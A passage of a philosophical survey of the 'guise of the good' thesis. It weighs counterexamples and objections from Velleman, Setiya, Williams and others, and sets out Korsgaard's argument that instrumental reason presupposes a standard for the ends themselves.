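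However, the radio man may lack a reason without lacking a purpose. Boswell notes a reviewer's suggestion that the man walks across the room *in order to* turn on the radio. Boswell thinks Quinn's most coherent response would be that the man's behaviour is directed at a goal, but that he doesn't do it for a reason. That response protects the intelligibility argument but weakens step 1, because the radio man still seems to act in order to get the radio on, and so to have a purpose. The argument would then show what acting for a reason requires, but having a purpose might require less. A defender of step 1 could say that the man is acting from compulsion and isn't really pursuing anything. This is plausible if his hand just shoots out whenever he passes a radio, but less so if he plans his walk to work so that he passes as many as possible.

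Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, offers another explanation of why the mud and the radios are so puzzling. She accepts that desires respond intelligently to the world, but thinks that humans can desire only what naturally attracts human beings, whether or not it appears good to them. She calls things that cannot attract us at all "adesirable". On her view, the man with the mud is hard to understand because mud doesn't attract people in that way, not because he sees no good in it.

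Both explanations fit the cases of the mud and the radios, but they differ when something attracts people who see nothing good in it. Most people can understand a man in a foul mood who wants to smash something precious, even if they have never done it. If he sees no good in smashing it, Yao's explanation is better, and a person can aim at something without treating it as worth bringing about. So we cannot judge the argument from intelligibility without also judging the counterexamples to its conclusion.

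### Wanting what seems worthless

Gary Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants this in spite of himself and doesn't value his opponent's injury at all.

Boyle and Lavin reply that philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition knew that people have such desires and understood them as a kind of mutiny, in which one faculty presents something as desirable while others deny that it is. A modern version of this reply identifies desires with appearances of the good instead of beliefs about it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has measured both. Similarly, hitting his opponent might look good to the squash player even though he firmly believes there is nothing good about it.

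The comparison shows that the squash player could see his desire this way, but not that he does. People who are asked about the lines will say that one looks longer. If we ask the squash player, he might say only that he felt like hitting the man. We then need evidence, other than the desire itself, that hitting him appeared good. Perhaps the player had a fleeting sense that his opponent deserved it, as Gregory (2013) suggests in *The Guise of Reasons*. That is believable about a bad loser, but it isn't obvious that every unwelcome urge comes with a similar impression.

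Most cases of weakness of will are compatible with the basic thesis, since someone who smokes although he judges that it would be better not to usually sees something good in smoking. His case is a problem for a stronger claim that Davidson defended, that if a person judges one action better than another, he wants to do it more. Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgments. The smoker judges that, *given everything he has considered*, it would be better not to smoke, but his unqualified judgment, the one he acts on, is that smoking is better. The two judgments don't contradict each other, but he is irrational because they don't match. Orsi mentions a more difficult smoker, who thinks that everything about smoking is bad, including the pleasure. Defenders can explain him only by saying that smoking still appears good to him, as they said about the squash player.

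Michael Stocker's cases of depression refute the claim that people want whatever they see as good, which some defenders of the guise of the good accept. A depressed person may judge that it would be good to see her friends and yet have no desire to see them. But the guise of the good, in its basic form, is the converse claim that people see whatever they want as good. Someone who wants nothing cannot be a counterexample to it, and step 1 requires only the basic form.

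Stocker's cases of despair are more troublesome. He imagines someone whose day has gone so badly that he decides to complete it by ruining the little he has accomplished. Boyle and Lavin answer that people in such moods often want to get even, and that to see an act as getting even is to see it as good in one respect. They admit that people sometimes want to get even with the day or the world and not with anyone who has done wrong, and they think that such people are acting out a fantasy of revenge. This fits someone who kicks a car that won't start, but it is hard to apply to Gregory's example of Jeff, who has quarrelled with his partner and, out of guilt and frustration, wants to destroy a project that has taken up much of his recent life. Jeff thinks that this would be bad for him and good for nobody, and it is difficult even to name a good that he might have in mind.

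### Wanting what is bad because it is bad

In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing pears he had no use for. "I had no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself," he writes. Milton's Satan goes further and resolves to make evil his good. Anscombe does not think Satan refutes the thesis. If asked what was good about being bad, he could answer that it preserved his liberty and that his will submitted to nobody. The young Augustine might similarly have enjoyed breaking a rule. But Velleman complains that Anscombe's Satan still loves the good and is "a rather sappy Satan." Gregory adds that ordinary people also value liberty and sometimes admire rebels, so on this account Satan differs from them only in how much weight he gives these things.

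Raz, in *The Guise of the Bad*, distinguishes two claims that such cases might support. One is that a person can do something because he believes it is bad. The other is that the features that make an action bad can motivate a person who has no false beliefs about it. The second claim is easier to accept. The pears belonged to someone else, which made taking them wrong and may also have made it exciting. A defender of the guise of the good can say that Augustine saw some good in the excitement. But if Augustine's description is accurate, he acted for the badness itself, and the excitement was at most a side effect.

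Raz has also argued that a perverse agent like Satan doesn't act for reasons at all, and that we understand him because he consistently inverts the values that guide other people. Gregory objects that this reply undermines one of the thesis's main attractions, the idea that desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth. Nobody can perversely believe something *because* it is false. If people can want things because they are bad, desire and belief are not as similar as the thesis suggests.

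Gregory's own solution is to replace goodness with reasons, so that people want to do only what they believe they have some reason to do. Jeff may think that destroying his project is somehow fitting, though bad. Gregory also borrows Raz's example of a miner who votes against closing his mine. The miner has no hope of keeping it open and says he is acting on principle. He may think his vote is right without thinking it is good in any way.

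Step 1 would need little revision after this change, because someone who thinks he has a reason to bring something about treats it as worth doing in a broad sense. Step 5 would be harder to support, because the standard would no longer obviously be goodness. But Gregory has trouble with another of Raz's examples, in which Johnny splashes in his bath because that is what fish do. Gregory says that Johnny believes he has a reason to splash, but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. There is little evidence for this belief apart from the splashing. Gregory criticises defenders of the guise of the good for crediting people with value judgments solely because of what they want, and his account of Johnny is open to much the same criticism.

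Recent defenders have been more willing to allow exceptions. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, treats the thesis as a claim about the capacity to act and argues that the usual counterexamples are atypical exercises of that capacity. Orsi describes a similar proposal, on which the thesis is like the statement that birds lay eggs, which is true even though many birds never lay one. Orsi worries that we can explain why a particular seagull lays no eggs by its genes or surroundings, whereas rational agents as such have no natural conditions of this kind. Even if the proposal works, it weakens the argument about purposes. If only *typical* purposes involve seeing some good in the outcome, Jeff may have an atypical one that relies on no standard.

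Mason (2025) raises a problem about people who act together. Partners can apparently collaborate a good deal without agreeing on what is good about what they are doing. Two neighbours might build a wall together, one for privacy and the other to keep the dog in. Each sees some good in it, so the thesis holds for each of them. But they are building the wall together, and there may be no single good for which they both build it.

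### Where a child's desire puts the good

Small children and dogs want things, but they probably have no concept of good. If every desire included the belief that its object was good, a dog without that concept could not want chocolate. Raz avoids this problem because his thesis is about intentions. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins keeps the thesis for desires and says that infants have "evaluative impressions", such as a feeling that it makes sense to grab a toy. Others compare desire with belief to revise the account of what it is to see something as good.

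Someone who believes that it is raining takes it to be true that it is raining. Truth here belongs to the attitude of believing, which presents its content as true. If truth had to be part of the content of every belief, believing that it is raining would require believing that it is true that it is raining, which would require believing that *this* is true, and so on without end. Some philosophers, among them Karl Schafer, think that goodness belongs to the attitude of desiring in the same way. On their view, when a dog wants to eat some chocolate, the content of its desire is just eating the chocolate. Wanting to eat it presents eating it as good, so the dog doesn't need a separate thought about goodness.

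Tenenbaum holds that goodness is the *formal aim* of desire. A formal aim is one we must attribute to anyone engaged in an activity, whatever else they are trying to do. Truth is the formal aim of belief, because any belief, whether about the weather or prime numbers, is correct only if it is true. If goodness is the formal aim of desire, then a desire for chocolate or for revenge misses its aim if there is nothing good about its object. Tenenbaum has also suggested that we can recognise this aim in a creature's behaviour when it moves in the right sort of way from what attracts it to what it settles on doing. A dog that wavers between the cupboard and its owner's call before choosing one might show this aim.

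Both of these proposals give up the concept reading but keep the correctness reading. A creature can have a desire that presents something as good, or that aims at the good, without a concept of goodness, just as a child can have beliefs before she has a concept of truth. The grass counter who has no concept of worth can therefore have such a desire too. But if there is nothing good about counting grass, his desire presents it as better than it is, or fails to achieve its formal aim.

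Treating desires as appearances does not by itself settle whether wanting something requires the concept of good. Someone to whom it appears that counting is good may need the concept to have that appearance, though he may not if appearances can represent value without concepts, as many philosophers think perceptual experiences represent their objects.

Whether the correctness reading is true depends on how far the comparison with belief holds. Gregory points out that no sum of money could make someone believe that grass is blue, and he thinks that no sum could make someone want to eat a saucer of mud. A person might well agree to eat it for the money, but they still wouldn't want the mud. Orsi reports another parallel. "I believe it is raining, but it isn't" sounds paradoxical, and "I want to use eye drops, but there is nothing good about using them" is supposed to sound equally paradoxical.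 The second sentence is odd, but the squash player could say something similar about hitting his opponent, and most people would take it as an honest admission. Velleman and Kieran Setiya reject the thesis on more general grounds.

### Boswell's objection

Boswell argues that anyone who puts goodness in the attitude can no longer explain why actions make sense. He starts from an objection of Setiya's. Raz had written that he could not choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines hearing that a woman is drinking coffee for exactly that reason, protesting that it makes no sense, and then learning that she *thinks* it is a reason to drink coffee. Learning this does not help him make sense of her action at all. Dave's case seems to confirm the point, since it struck him that he should kneel in the road, and he still had no idea why he was doing it.

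Boswell replies that an action makes sense only if the agent sees a specific kind of good in it, such as pleasure, health, honour or revenge. The bare thought that the action is good, or that one ought to do it, is not enough. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we may wonder how she came to believe that, but we understand what she is trying to do.

This is hard to combine with the proposals about force and formal aim. Presenting something as good and aiming at the good are common to all desires, so they don't distinguish wanting a cake because it is tasty from wanting to win because of the glory. Boswell argues that if an appetite for cake presents it *as tasty*, and not merely as good, then tastiness is part of the desire's content, because tastiness is a property of the cake.

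Tenenbaum instead holds that people desire things from different perspectives. In his example, Sue throws stones at Ms S's boat out of envy. She doesn't have to think about her envy for it to shape which actions she takes seriously and make her irritable when anyone praises the boat. Boswell answers that Sue may not know she is envious and may think only that Ms S needs taking down a peg. In that case her envy explains her stone-throwing to us but not to her, just as the repressed fear would explain Dave's kneeling. If Tenenbaum adds that Sue must be conscious of the relevant good, that good becomes part of the content of her mental state.

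A possible reply is that the content of a desire might specify only an ordinary feature, such as the sweetness of the cake, while the attitude presents that feature as good, so the content needn't be evaluative. But in Boswell's example, a man puts a book on his roof because that will make seventeen green books there, which seems to him the number he ought to have. His thought contains a definite feature and a sense that it counts in favour of the action, and we still can't see the point of what he does. Someone who gives this reply would have to explain why sweetness gives an action a point and the number seventeen doesn't, without saying that the person recognises sweetness as a kind of good.

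Even if Boswell is right, his argument wouldn't restore the concept reading, because he suspects that a motivation's content can be evaluative without being conceptual. He also doesn't refute the correctness reading, since its defenders could still rely on the comparison between desire and belief. But they would have to give up the argument that first attracted many of them to the guise of the good.

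### False or empty

Tenenbaum describes a dilemma that Velleman and Peter Railton have posed for the thesis that everyone who wants something aims at the good. If the good is something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, because people also aim at other things. Any other definite candidate would probably do no better. If the good is just whatever people aim at, the thesis is true but trivial, because it means only that people aim at what they aim at.

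Thomas Hobbes gave a definition of the second kind in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that a man calls good whatever is the object of his appetite or desire. By this definition, the grass counter calls counting good because he wants to do it, whereas on the traditional view he wants to do it because it seems good to him. Hobbes's definition makes step 1 easy to accept, but only by making step 2 false. If calling a final goal good only reflects that he wants it, the grass counter cannot want to count and be mistaken in calling it good. His goal then has no standard to fail, so an argument that begins with Hobbes's definition never reaches step 4.

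Clark defends a middle position between the two halves of the dilemma. He argues that a good life can be something that everyone who reasons about what to do must aim at, without being *defined* as what such people aim at. This requires the idea of a good life to have what he calls "a semantic life of its own". For example, two sisters might disagree about whether their father, who achieved everything he set out to do, had a good life. They understand each other, although they share no theory of the good and neither takes "a good life" to mean getting what one aims at. This convincingly answers the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't show that everyone does aim at a good life. Jeff, who is about to destroy his own work, doesn't seem to.

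Tenenbaum replies that even a purely formal notion of the good can constrain how people reason. The idea that belief aims at truth doesn't settle which beliefs are true, but it helps explain what is wrong with believing something on poor evidence. Similarly, if action aims at the good, someone who acts for bad reasons can be criticized by a standard internal to action. On this view, sound practical reasoning preserves goodness as valid theoretical reasoning preserves truth. The thesis therefore isn't empty, but although it implies that the grass counter's counting could fail to be good, it doesn't specify what would make it fail.

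Yao argues that defenders cannot treat the thesis as purely formal and also use it to explain why some desires are unintelligible. When Stocker describes people who want to destroy things, some defenders answer that the thesis doesn't restrict what people can want, so no terrible desire could count against it. But then it doesn't rule out wanting a saucer of mud either, because a person could present mud as good as easily as anything else. If the thesis does rule out that desire, it must limit what human beings can see as good, and Stocker's examples become relevant again. Anyone who uses the argument from intelligibility therefore has to say something about which kinds of good there are, and accept the risk that people like Jeff want things that belong to none of them.

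## The reply that wanting needs no thought of the good

Cases like Jeff's and the squash player's have not settled whether people want things only under the guise of the good. Tenenbaum suspects that examples alone never will, because each side can redescribe the other's examples. David Hume, David Velleman, Kieran Setiya and Bernard Williams offer more general reasons for rejecting step 1 or step 2.

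### Hume on passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that a passion is "an original existence" without "any representative quality", a line that Tenenbaum cites as a rejection of the guise of the good. Hume thought that passions, including desires, represent nothing, so they can't get anything wrong in the way a portrait can misrepresent its sitter. He compared being angry, in this respect, to being more than five feet tall.

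Hume allowed that a passion can depend on a mistake. Someone may long for a fruit because he wrongly believes it is delicious, and the longing will stop when he learns the truth. But the mistake was in his belief about the fruit, not in the longing. If Hume is right, step 2 is false. The grass counter may be wrong about how many blades there are or how long the light will last, but once he has corrected all such beliefs, his desire to count contains no further claim that could be wrong.

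The argument is flawed because desires, unlike headaches, are about things. A desire for tea, for example, is about tea, and two people can want outcomes that could not both happen. Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is therefore too strong, at least for desires. His modern followers usually say instead that desires represent things differently from beliefs.

### Being satisfied and being correct

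Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, and the believer should change it if it doesn't. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it, but a mismatch is no reason to drop the desire. Anscombe compared belief to an inventory of what is already on the shelves and desire to a shopping list of what to put there.

Whether a desire is satisfied doesn't settle whether it is correct. Suppose the grass counter wants to finish a lawn by Friday. Whether he finishes or rain stops him, it remains a question whether he was right to want this. A belief, by contrast, is correct if it is true. If he believes that the lawn has 40,212 blades and it does, there is no further question about whether his belief is correct.

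Direction of fit does not establish the conclusion Humeans often draw from it, that desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied but never correct or incorrect. An order has the same direction of fit as a desire, since soldiers either carry it out or don't, but they can perfectly carry out an order that the officer should never have given. A Humean will reply that military law or morality condemns the order, and that giving an order doesn't itself involve an attempt to give the right one. This may be so, but it is a further claim about orders, beyond their direction of fit. Similarly, someone who denies that desires can be correct has to show that wanting something involves no attempt to want the right thing.

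### What desire aims at, according to Velleman

Velleman tries to show that an agent can want something without thinking it good. He thinks philosophers came to regard desires as value judgments partly because they wanted to treat motivation as a kind of reasoning. In an example of Davidson's, a cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will do it. Nothing useful follows from "I improve the taste of the stew" and "Sage will improve the taste". Davidson therefore expresses the desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", which lets the cook infer that adding sage is desirable. Velleman objects that the cook can be moved by a desire without ever grasping the sentence that would naturally express it.

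A defender of Davidson might say that a desire's direction of fit already includes the value judgment. To want something is to regard it as something to bring about, which sounds like regarding it as good. Velleman answers that we must distinguish an attitude's direction of fit from its *constitutive aim*, the aim it must have to be that kind of attitude.

Velleman begins with belief. Someone might believe that a lawn has 40,212 blades of grass, assume it for the sake of argument or fantasise about it. All three attitudes represent the lawn as already being that way, so they have the same direction of fit. They differ in what controls them. People assume whatever helps an argument along and fantasise about whatever excites them, but they normally keep a belief only while the evidence seems to support it. He concludes that belief aims at truth and that assumptions and fantasies don't.

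Desire also belongs to a family of attitudes, including wishing and hoping, that represent something as to be brought about. According to Velleman, a person can wish for what seems impossible and hope for what already seems to be true, but she can desire only what seems to be a possible future outcome. He therefore proposes that desire aims at the attainable. If desire instead differed from wishing as belief differs from fantasy, then to desire something would be to try to get right what really is to be brought about. In his view, however, regarding something as to be brought about is no more a judgment of its value than a fantasy is a judgment of truth.

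According to a review of Tenenbaum's book *Appearances of the Good*, he uses "good" to mean something like "to be done". He and Velleman could therefore agree that an agent who wants something regards it as to be done. They disagree about whether wanting it includes aiming to be right about whether it is to be done.

The evidence that desire aims at the attainable is fairly weak, since it largely concerns which attitudes we are willing to call desires. Velleman also offers this aim only as a necessary condition, so desire could aim at the good as well. His case therefore depends on his claim that there are no comparable grounds for thinking that desire aims at the good.

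Even if he is right, a goal can fail a standard that doesn't depend on the agent having that goal. If a digger tears up a lawn overnight, a grass counter who still wants to count its blades wants something unattainable. Attainability is a standard for the goal, though not a very interesting one. It doesn't determine whether counting is worth doing, and it is far from the goodness or justice that step 5 requires.

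### Does Satan make evil his good?

Velleman's other argument depends on the possibility of perverse desires. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is obviously false. A person can only assume it, perhaps to work out whether she would still fit through a door. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, nobody could want something conceived of as bad either. But Milton's Satan seems to do so when he says, "Evil be thou my Good."

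If Satan's good is whatever he sets out to pursue, he makes evil his good just by resolving to pursue it, and he needn't think any better of it than before. Velleman reads Satan's line this way. If his good is instead what he judges valuable, he would have to stop thinking of evil as bad, and Velleman says he would then be "just another well-intentioned fool."

Milton's next lines support Anscombe, who thought Satan could name some good in being bad. Satan adds that through evil he at least shares an empire with the king of heaven, and might rule more than half of it. He apparently values power, and evil is his way of getting it.

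But Velleman's argument doesn't depend on Milton's Satan, because he claims only that the concept of desire allows for perverse desires, even if human psychology happens to prevent them. Fremstedal (2023) likewise notes that diabolic evil could be conceptually possible without ever occurring. We can therefore imagine a different Satan, who has no interest in empire and wants evil only because it is bad.

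Tenenbaum asks why this Satan wouldn't also be attracted to foul-tasting food, badly played music and boring activities, since these are bad too. If only moral badness attracts him, something about it may appeal to him, and a defender of the guise of the good can look for an apparent good there. The challenge is reasonable, but Satan might have no further reason for preferring moral badness, in which case he would still want something under a description that counts against it.

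A better answer is that Velleman relies too heavily on the comparison with belief. If desires are appearances of the good, as some defenders said of the squash player's desire, Satan could want what he knows to be bad, and his desire could still be a mistake. But Satan wants evil because he knows it is bad, whereas an optical illusion doesn't arise because someone knows it is false. Comparing desires to appearances therefore explains desires that persist despite a contrary judgment better than desires that arise from one.

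Velleman also argues that *reasons* for acting needn't present an action as good. He imagines being in such despair that he smashes crockery because it seems a worthless thing to do. He doesn't do it to feel better, since trying to feel better seems absurd to him. If smashing things seemed good for someone in his condition, he would avoid it. But he still cares about doing what makes sense given his despair, so he acts for a reason.

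This example counts against step 5 more than against the earlier steps. If a man would put the plate down once smashing it stopped making sense to him, he is applying a standard that his goal could fail. But that standard is intelligibility rather than goodness. Velleman later made intelligibility part of his account of what action aims at.

### Acting for what one thinks is no reason

Setiya's argument doesn't require despair or diabolic evil. He accepts Anscombe's view that someone who acts intentionally can answer the question "Why are you doing that?" But a reason that explains an action need not justify it, since people often act for bad reasons. As Tenenbaum sets out the argument, these two statements are compatible:

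1. A person is doing something because of a certain fact.
2. That fact gives her no reason to believe that doing it is good in any way.

If both statements can be true of her, it seems she could believe both. She would then know what she was doing and why, without seeing any good in it.

Suppose a woman sits through the second half of a dreadful play because she paid for her ticket. She knows that she has lost the money whether she stays or leaves, so she doesn't think the price is a reason to stay. A friend could truly say that she is staying because she paid and that she doesn't think the price is a reason to stay, and it seems that she could say the same about herself.

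Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be compatible even though nobody can believe both about herself. In Moore's paradox, for example, Anna's friend can say that it is raining and that Anna doesn't believe it, but Anna can't sensibly say so herself. In his handbook entry, Tenenbaum adds that it isn't clear that people can normally judge something true on grounds they consider inadequate. It would be strange for Anna to say that it will rain tomorrow while admitting that her only ground for thinking so is a horoscope and that horoscopes are no evidence.

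This reply shows that Setiya needs a further premise, but not that the premise is false. Anna's remark about the rain is odd because, by saying that it is raining, she expresses a belief that she then denies having. The theatregoer's remark would be odd in the same way only if staying because of the ticket expressed the view that the ticket was a reason to stay, which Setiya denies. In any case, the theatregoer's remark doesn't sound odd. People do say that they are only staying because they paid, and that this is silly.

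A defender could say that by staying she treats the price as a reason, even though she doesn't believe it is one. This is consistent if acting can present something as good without the agent believing it is good. But the defender then concedes that Setiya is right about what she believes, and still has to show that some other state of hers presents staying as good.

Another reply is that Setiya considers only what the agent believes about her reason, not how she came to believe it. Boswell's example of Dave, who knelt in the road without knowing why, may illustrate this. Suppose a psychologist had told him, as he knelt, about the repressed fear behind it, and he had believed her. He would have had a true answer to "Why?", but only as a patient has a diagnosis, and the fear still wouldn't have been *his* reason. On this reply, the agent's belief about why she is acting must come partly from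 her own view of what favours the action, or at least from a disposition to judge that something does.

The psychologist example makes it plausible that the origin of the belief matters, but it doesn't show that the right origin is a judgment of value. Perhaps Dave lacked a decision instead, because he never settled on kneeling in order to be forgiven. An opponent can say that people know their reasons because they choose them, and that choosing a reason doesn't require thinking it a good one. Still, appealing to a disposition helps with the theatregoer, who may be inclined to judge that leaving would waste her money even though she knows better.

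### Williams's extra step

In a short passage of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams criticises a Kantian argument that tries to ground morality in rational agency. The argument is that people who want certain outcomes must think those outcomes good. They need freedom to secure them, so they must think their own freedom good too, and to be consistent, they must also value other people's freedom. Williams rejects the first claim because he thinks it takes "an extra step" to go from wanting something to saying that it is good. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, draws three arguments from the passage, though he leaves open whether Williams intended them.

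The argument from *personal ends* is that calling something good implies a perspective from which other people could also recognise it as good. Someone who wants his football team to win may have no such perspective in mind. The argument from *immediate ends* is that someone with a passing want needn't even think that satisfying it would be good *for him*, because that thought involves his longer-term interests. A man who suddenly feels like kicking a stone along the pavement needn't have any view about how it will affect his life.

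Orsi calls the remaining argument the *one-desire argument*. Suppose a nun finds value only in living spiritually. If wanting something always involved seeing value in it, she couldn't want anything else, but she could surely also want sex. Williams adds that a person with only one desire, such as a grass counter who wants only to count, might have no value in his life at all. According to the guise of the good, he must see some value in counting.

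The obvious reply is that Williams is thinking of value *judgments*, whereas a desire may involve only an appearance of good, or an attitude that takes something as good. The nun could judge that only the spiritual life has value, although sex also appears good to her. Orsi answers that if sex appears good to her, she faces a conflict of values and so hasn't put all value into one desire. This seems too quick, because someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees one as longer but gives no credence to its being longer. Similarly, sex can appear good to the nun without her giving it any value.

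Orsi's answer is more convincing for personal and immediate ends. The difficulty there is with the notion of good itself, so it remains even if kicking the stone only *appears* good to the man, because we still have to say in what way it appears good. Orsi considers whether it might appear good only here and now, or only in the man's own life and not in the life of anyone exactly like him. He thinks philosophers would be inventing these kinds of good just to save their theory. The man also can't say that the good in kicking the stone is that he finds it good, because we could still ask what he finds good about it.

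Replacing goodness with reasons, as Gregory does, may not help. If the man has a reason to kick the stone, then presumably anyone in exactly the same circumstances has one too, and it is doubtful that his whim commits him to that. Orsi doesn't think this point is conclusive. Another option, which Hazlett (2019) suggests in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, is to admit that attitudes such as people's special concern for themselves don't correspond to what is absolutely good, and to treat them as a kind of illusion. This might preserve the guise of the good, but it would mean that much ordinary wanting is mistaken.

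Orsi concludes that none of the replies he considers succeeds. But he doesn't think the arguments from personal and immediate ends refute the guise of the good, because they rest on counterexamples that a sufficiently powerful theory might override. He considers the one-desire argument harder to dismiss. He suggests that defenders might try a looser thesis, on which an agent must see some, but not necessarily all, of her ends as good. Step 1 would then fail, because it is about every purpose. A person who cared deeply about her family could kick a stone for no apparent good and still have a purpose in doing so.

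### Tracking the good without a concept of it

Setiya's and Williams's arguments work best against the view that agents must have some belief or thought about the value of what they are doing. They are weaker against the view that desire has the *function* of tracking the good, whatever the agent thinks. *Aiming at the good* (2015) defends a related version of the guise of the good, based on a teleological conception of practical attitudes. This version is meant to apply to animals, avoid demanding too much thought from agents, and allow that people can knowingly do what is bad.

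Perception shows how a state could have such a function. A frog's visual system has the function of representing where things are, and it can be wrong, although frogs have no concept of accuracy. Velleman gives a similar account of belief. He writes that its aim can lie in the design of a person's cognitive faculties, including design by evolution, so a believer may lack the concepts needed to form that aim herself. A mechanism designed to track the truth can also fail. Velleman doesn't think desire tracks the good in this way, but his account of belief shows what that claim would mean.

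In *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, Shaw (2021) defends a similar view of "basic" desires, such as a craving for something sweet. Shaw imagines Tom, who wants a slice of rather dry cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters Tom so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and no longer thinks he has any reason to eat the cake, but he still feels drawn to it, so his desire isn't a belief about reasons. Shaw proposes that basic desires attune us to reasons because of their biological function, which they could have even in a child who cannot think about reasons.

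To extend this to purposes in general, a defender would first have to show that something regulates desires according to how good their objects are. There is some evidence for this. People who get sick after eating oysters often stop wanting them, even if they know that a stomach virus was to blame. Their desire seems to respond to how the meal turned out rather than to their beliefs about oysters. Velleman could answer that a craving for oysters that survived the illness would still be a desire, so responding to the good isn't part of what makes something a desire. But the craving might have the function of responding to the good and fail to perform it, like Millikan's diseased heart.

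The defender would also have to show that desires track what is good for a creature, not just what helps it reproduce. The male antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mates so intensively in its only breeding season that it dies soon afterwards. If the only function of its urge to mate is to produce offspring, the urge is working perfectly, but it is hard to believe that the urge tracks what is good for the animal.

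A desire can fail in its function without being mistaken, just as a heart that stops pumping has failed but isn't wrong about anything. To be wrong about its object, a desire would have to represent how good that object is. It might do so if an animal used the strength of its desires to compare the worth of different outcomes. A dog's strong desire for poisonous chocolate would then represent the chocolate as better than it is. If the desire only moves the dog to eat the chocolate, it could be harmful without misrepresenting anything.

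Finally, this function would have to cover unusual final goals as well as hunger and thirst. Shaw allows that people can develop basic desires to accumulate money or visit Mars, although these have no direct connection with biological needs. Vision can be right or wrong about a television screen, which our ancestors never saw, because its function is general. Desire would need a similarly general function to be right or wrong about counting grass. If it evolved only to secure particular things such as food and mates, the wish to count grass might be a by-product that is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, some people sneeze when they look at the sun, and the sneeze isn't a mistake about the sun even though sneezing has the function of clearing the nose.

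## Whether taking means to a goal presupposes that the goal is worth pursuing

Even people who reject the guise of the good usually accept the *instrumental principle*, which requires an agent to take the means he believes necessary to his ends or else give up the ends. A Humean may have no opinion about whether counting grass is worthwhile, but will still say that the grass counter ought to bring a notebook if he can't count a lawn without one. If this requirement depends on a standard for ends, Humeans already rely on such a standard, and step 1 may have support that doesn't come from a theory of desire.

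Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that the requirement to take the means to one's ends, known as the instrumental principle, depends on a standard for the ends themselves. She observes that most philosophers find it obvious that practical reason includes this requirement. They disagree about whether it requires anything more, such as morality or prudence, but have said little about where the "ought" in the instrumental principle comes from.

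### Korsgaard's argument

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant against Korsgaard's criticisms, quotes two versions of the instrumental principle that she considers. One gives a reason to take the means to anyone who *has a reason* to pursue the end, and the other gives one to anyone who *is going* to pursue it. She objects that the second derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone will do. The first avoids this only by starting from a reason to pursue the end, and that reason cannot always come from some further end. So someone who accepts only the instrumental principle cannot explain why wanting a thing is a reason to pursue it.

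A Humean might answer that people don't need a reason for their ends, because wanting an end reliably moves them to take the means. Korsgaard replies that a practical reason has to guide people as well as move them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle can guide an agent only if the agent could fail to follow it.
2. If an agent's end is simply whatever he ends up pursuing, he cannot fail to follow the instrumental principle, because he no longer has the end once he stops taking the means.
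3. So the principle can guide him only if he can be committed to an end while failing to pursue it.
4. To be committed to an end in this way is to regard it as something one has reason to pursue.
5. So the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because it guides only agents who regard some ends as worth pursuing.

Korsgaard's example is a patient called Howard, who wants a long life but is so afraid of needles that he refuses the injections it depends on. If Howard's end is whatever he actually pursues, then his end is to avoid needles, and refusing the injections achieves it. *Korsgaard 03* (2018), a blog post that defends a desire-based view, quotes her remark that fear then "determines what Howard's preferred end is" and his refusal is not irrational. Howard fails to take the means to his end only if he is still committed to a long life. Korsgaard thinks this commitment requires him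 to see a reason to live long, not just to have a wish that his fear outweighs.

The blogger answers that Howard has good reason to get rid of his fear, perhaps through therapy, because it thwarts so many of his other desires. This is sensible advice, but the blogger is criticising the fear and not the refusal, since he or she accepts that Howard has more reason to avoid the needle while the fear lasts. The blogger also judges one of Howard's ends by his others, which can't be done for a man whose only final goal is to count grass. The blogger concedes Korsgaard's main point too, by treating the instrumental principle as a description of how desires select actions and saying that we don't need it as a guide. A Humean who agrees can predict that the grass counter will bring a notebook, but can't say that he ought to.

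It is less clear how much Korsgaard's argument would establish. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes a passage in which she concludes that hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people because of their ends, cannot exist without categorical ones, which apply whatever their ends are. She then weakens this twice, first to the claim that there must be principles directing us to certain ends, and then to the claim that there must be *something* that gives our ends normative status. Her argument supports at most the last claim. It also concerns what Howard regards as a reason. If he is wrong to think he has any reason to live long, he may simply also be wrong to think he has to take the means.

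Korsgaard's own example of a "heroic existentialist" suggests how weak the last claim is. As Wallace (2001) describes him in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, this person sees nothing independently good about the end he has chosen, but thinks his choice created a reason to pursue it. His end has the status Korsgaard requires. But any other end would have had the same status if he had chosen it, so he isn't applying a standard that his end could fail. Korsgaard seems unsure whether anyone could have this attitude. If someone could, her argument supports step 1 without supporting steps 2 to 4.

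### Hampton on the authority of instrumental norms

The American philosopher Jean Hampton used the instrumental principle against naturalists, who try to explain "ought" without any facts that science could not recognise. Many naturalists find it mysterious that morality could bind people whatever they want, but not that people ought to take the means to what they want. Finlay's *Against All Reason* quotes Hampton's reply that a hypothetical "ought" may depend on a desire but is not the same thing as a desire. If Howard wants to live, the requirement that he act on that desire is a further fact. So if the authority of moral requirements is mysterious, the authority of this requirement is too.

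A naturalist could suggest that everyone has a further desire to take the means to their ends. But this desire would be contingent, and if Howard lacked it, he would still seem irrational if he refused the only treatment that could get him what he is determined to have.

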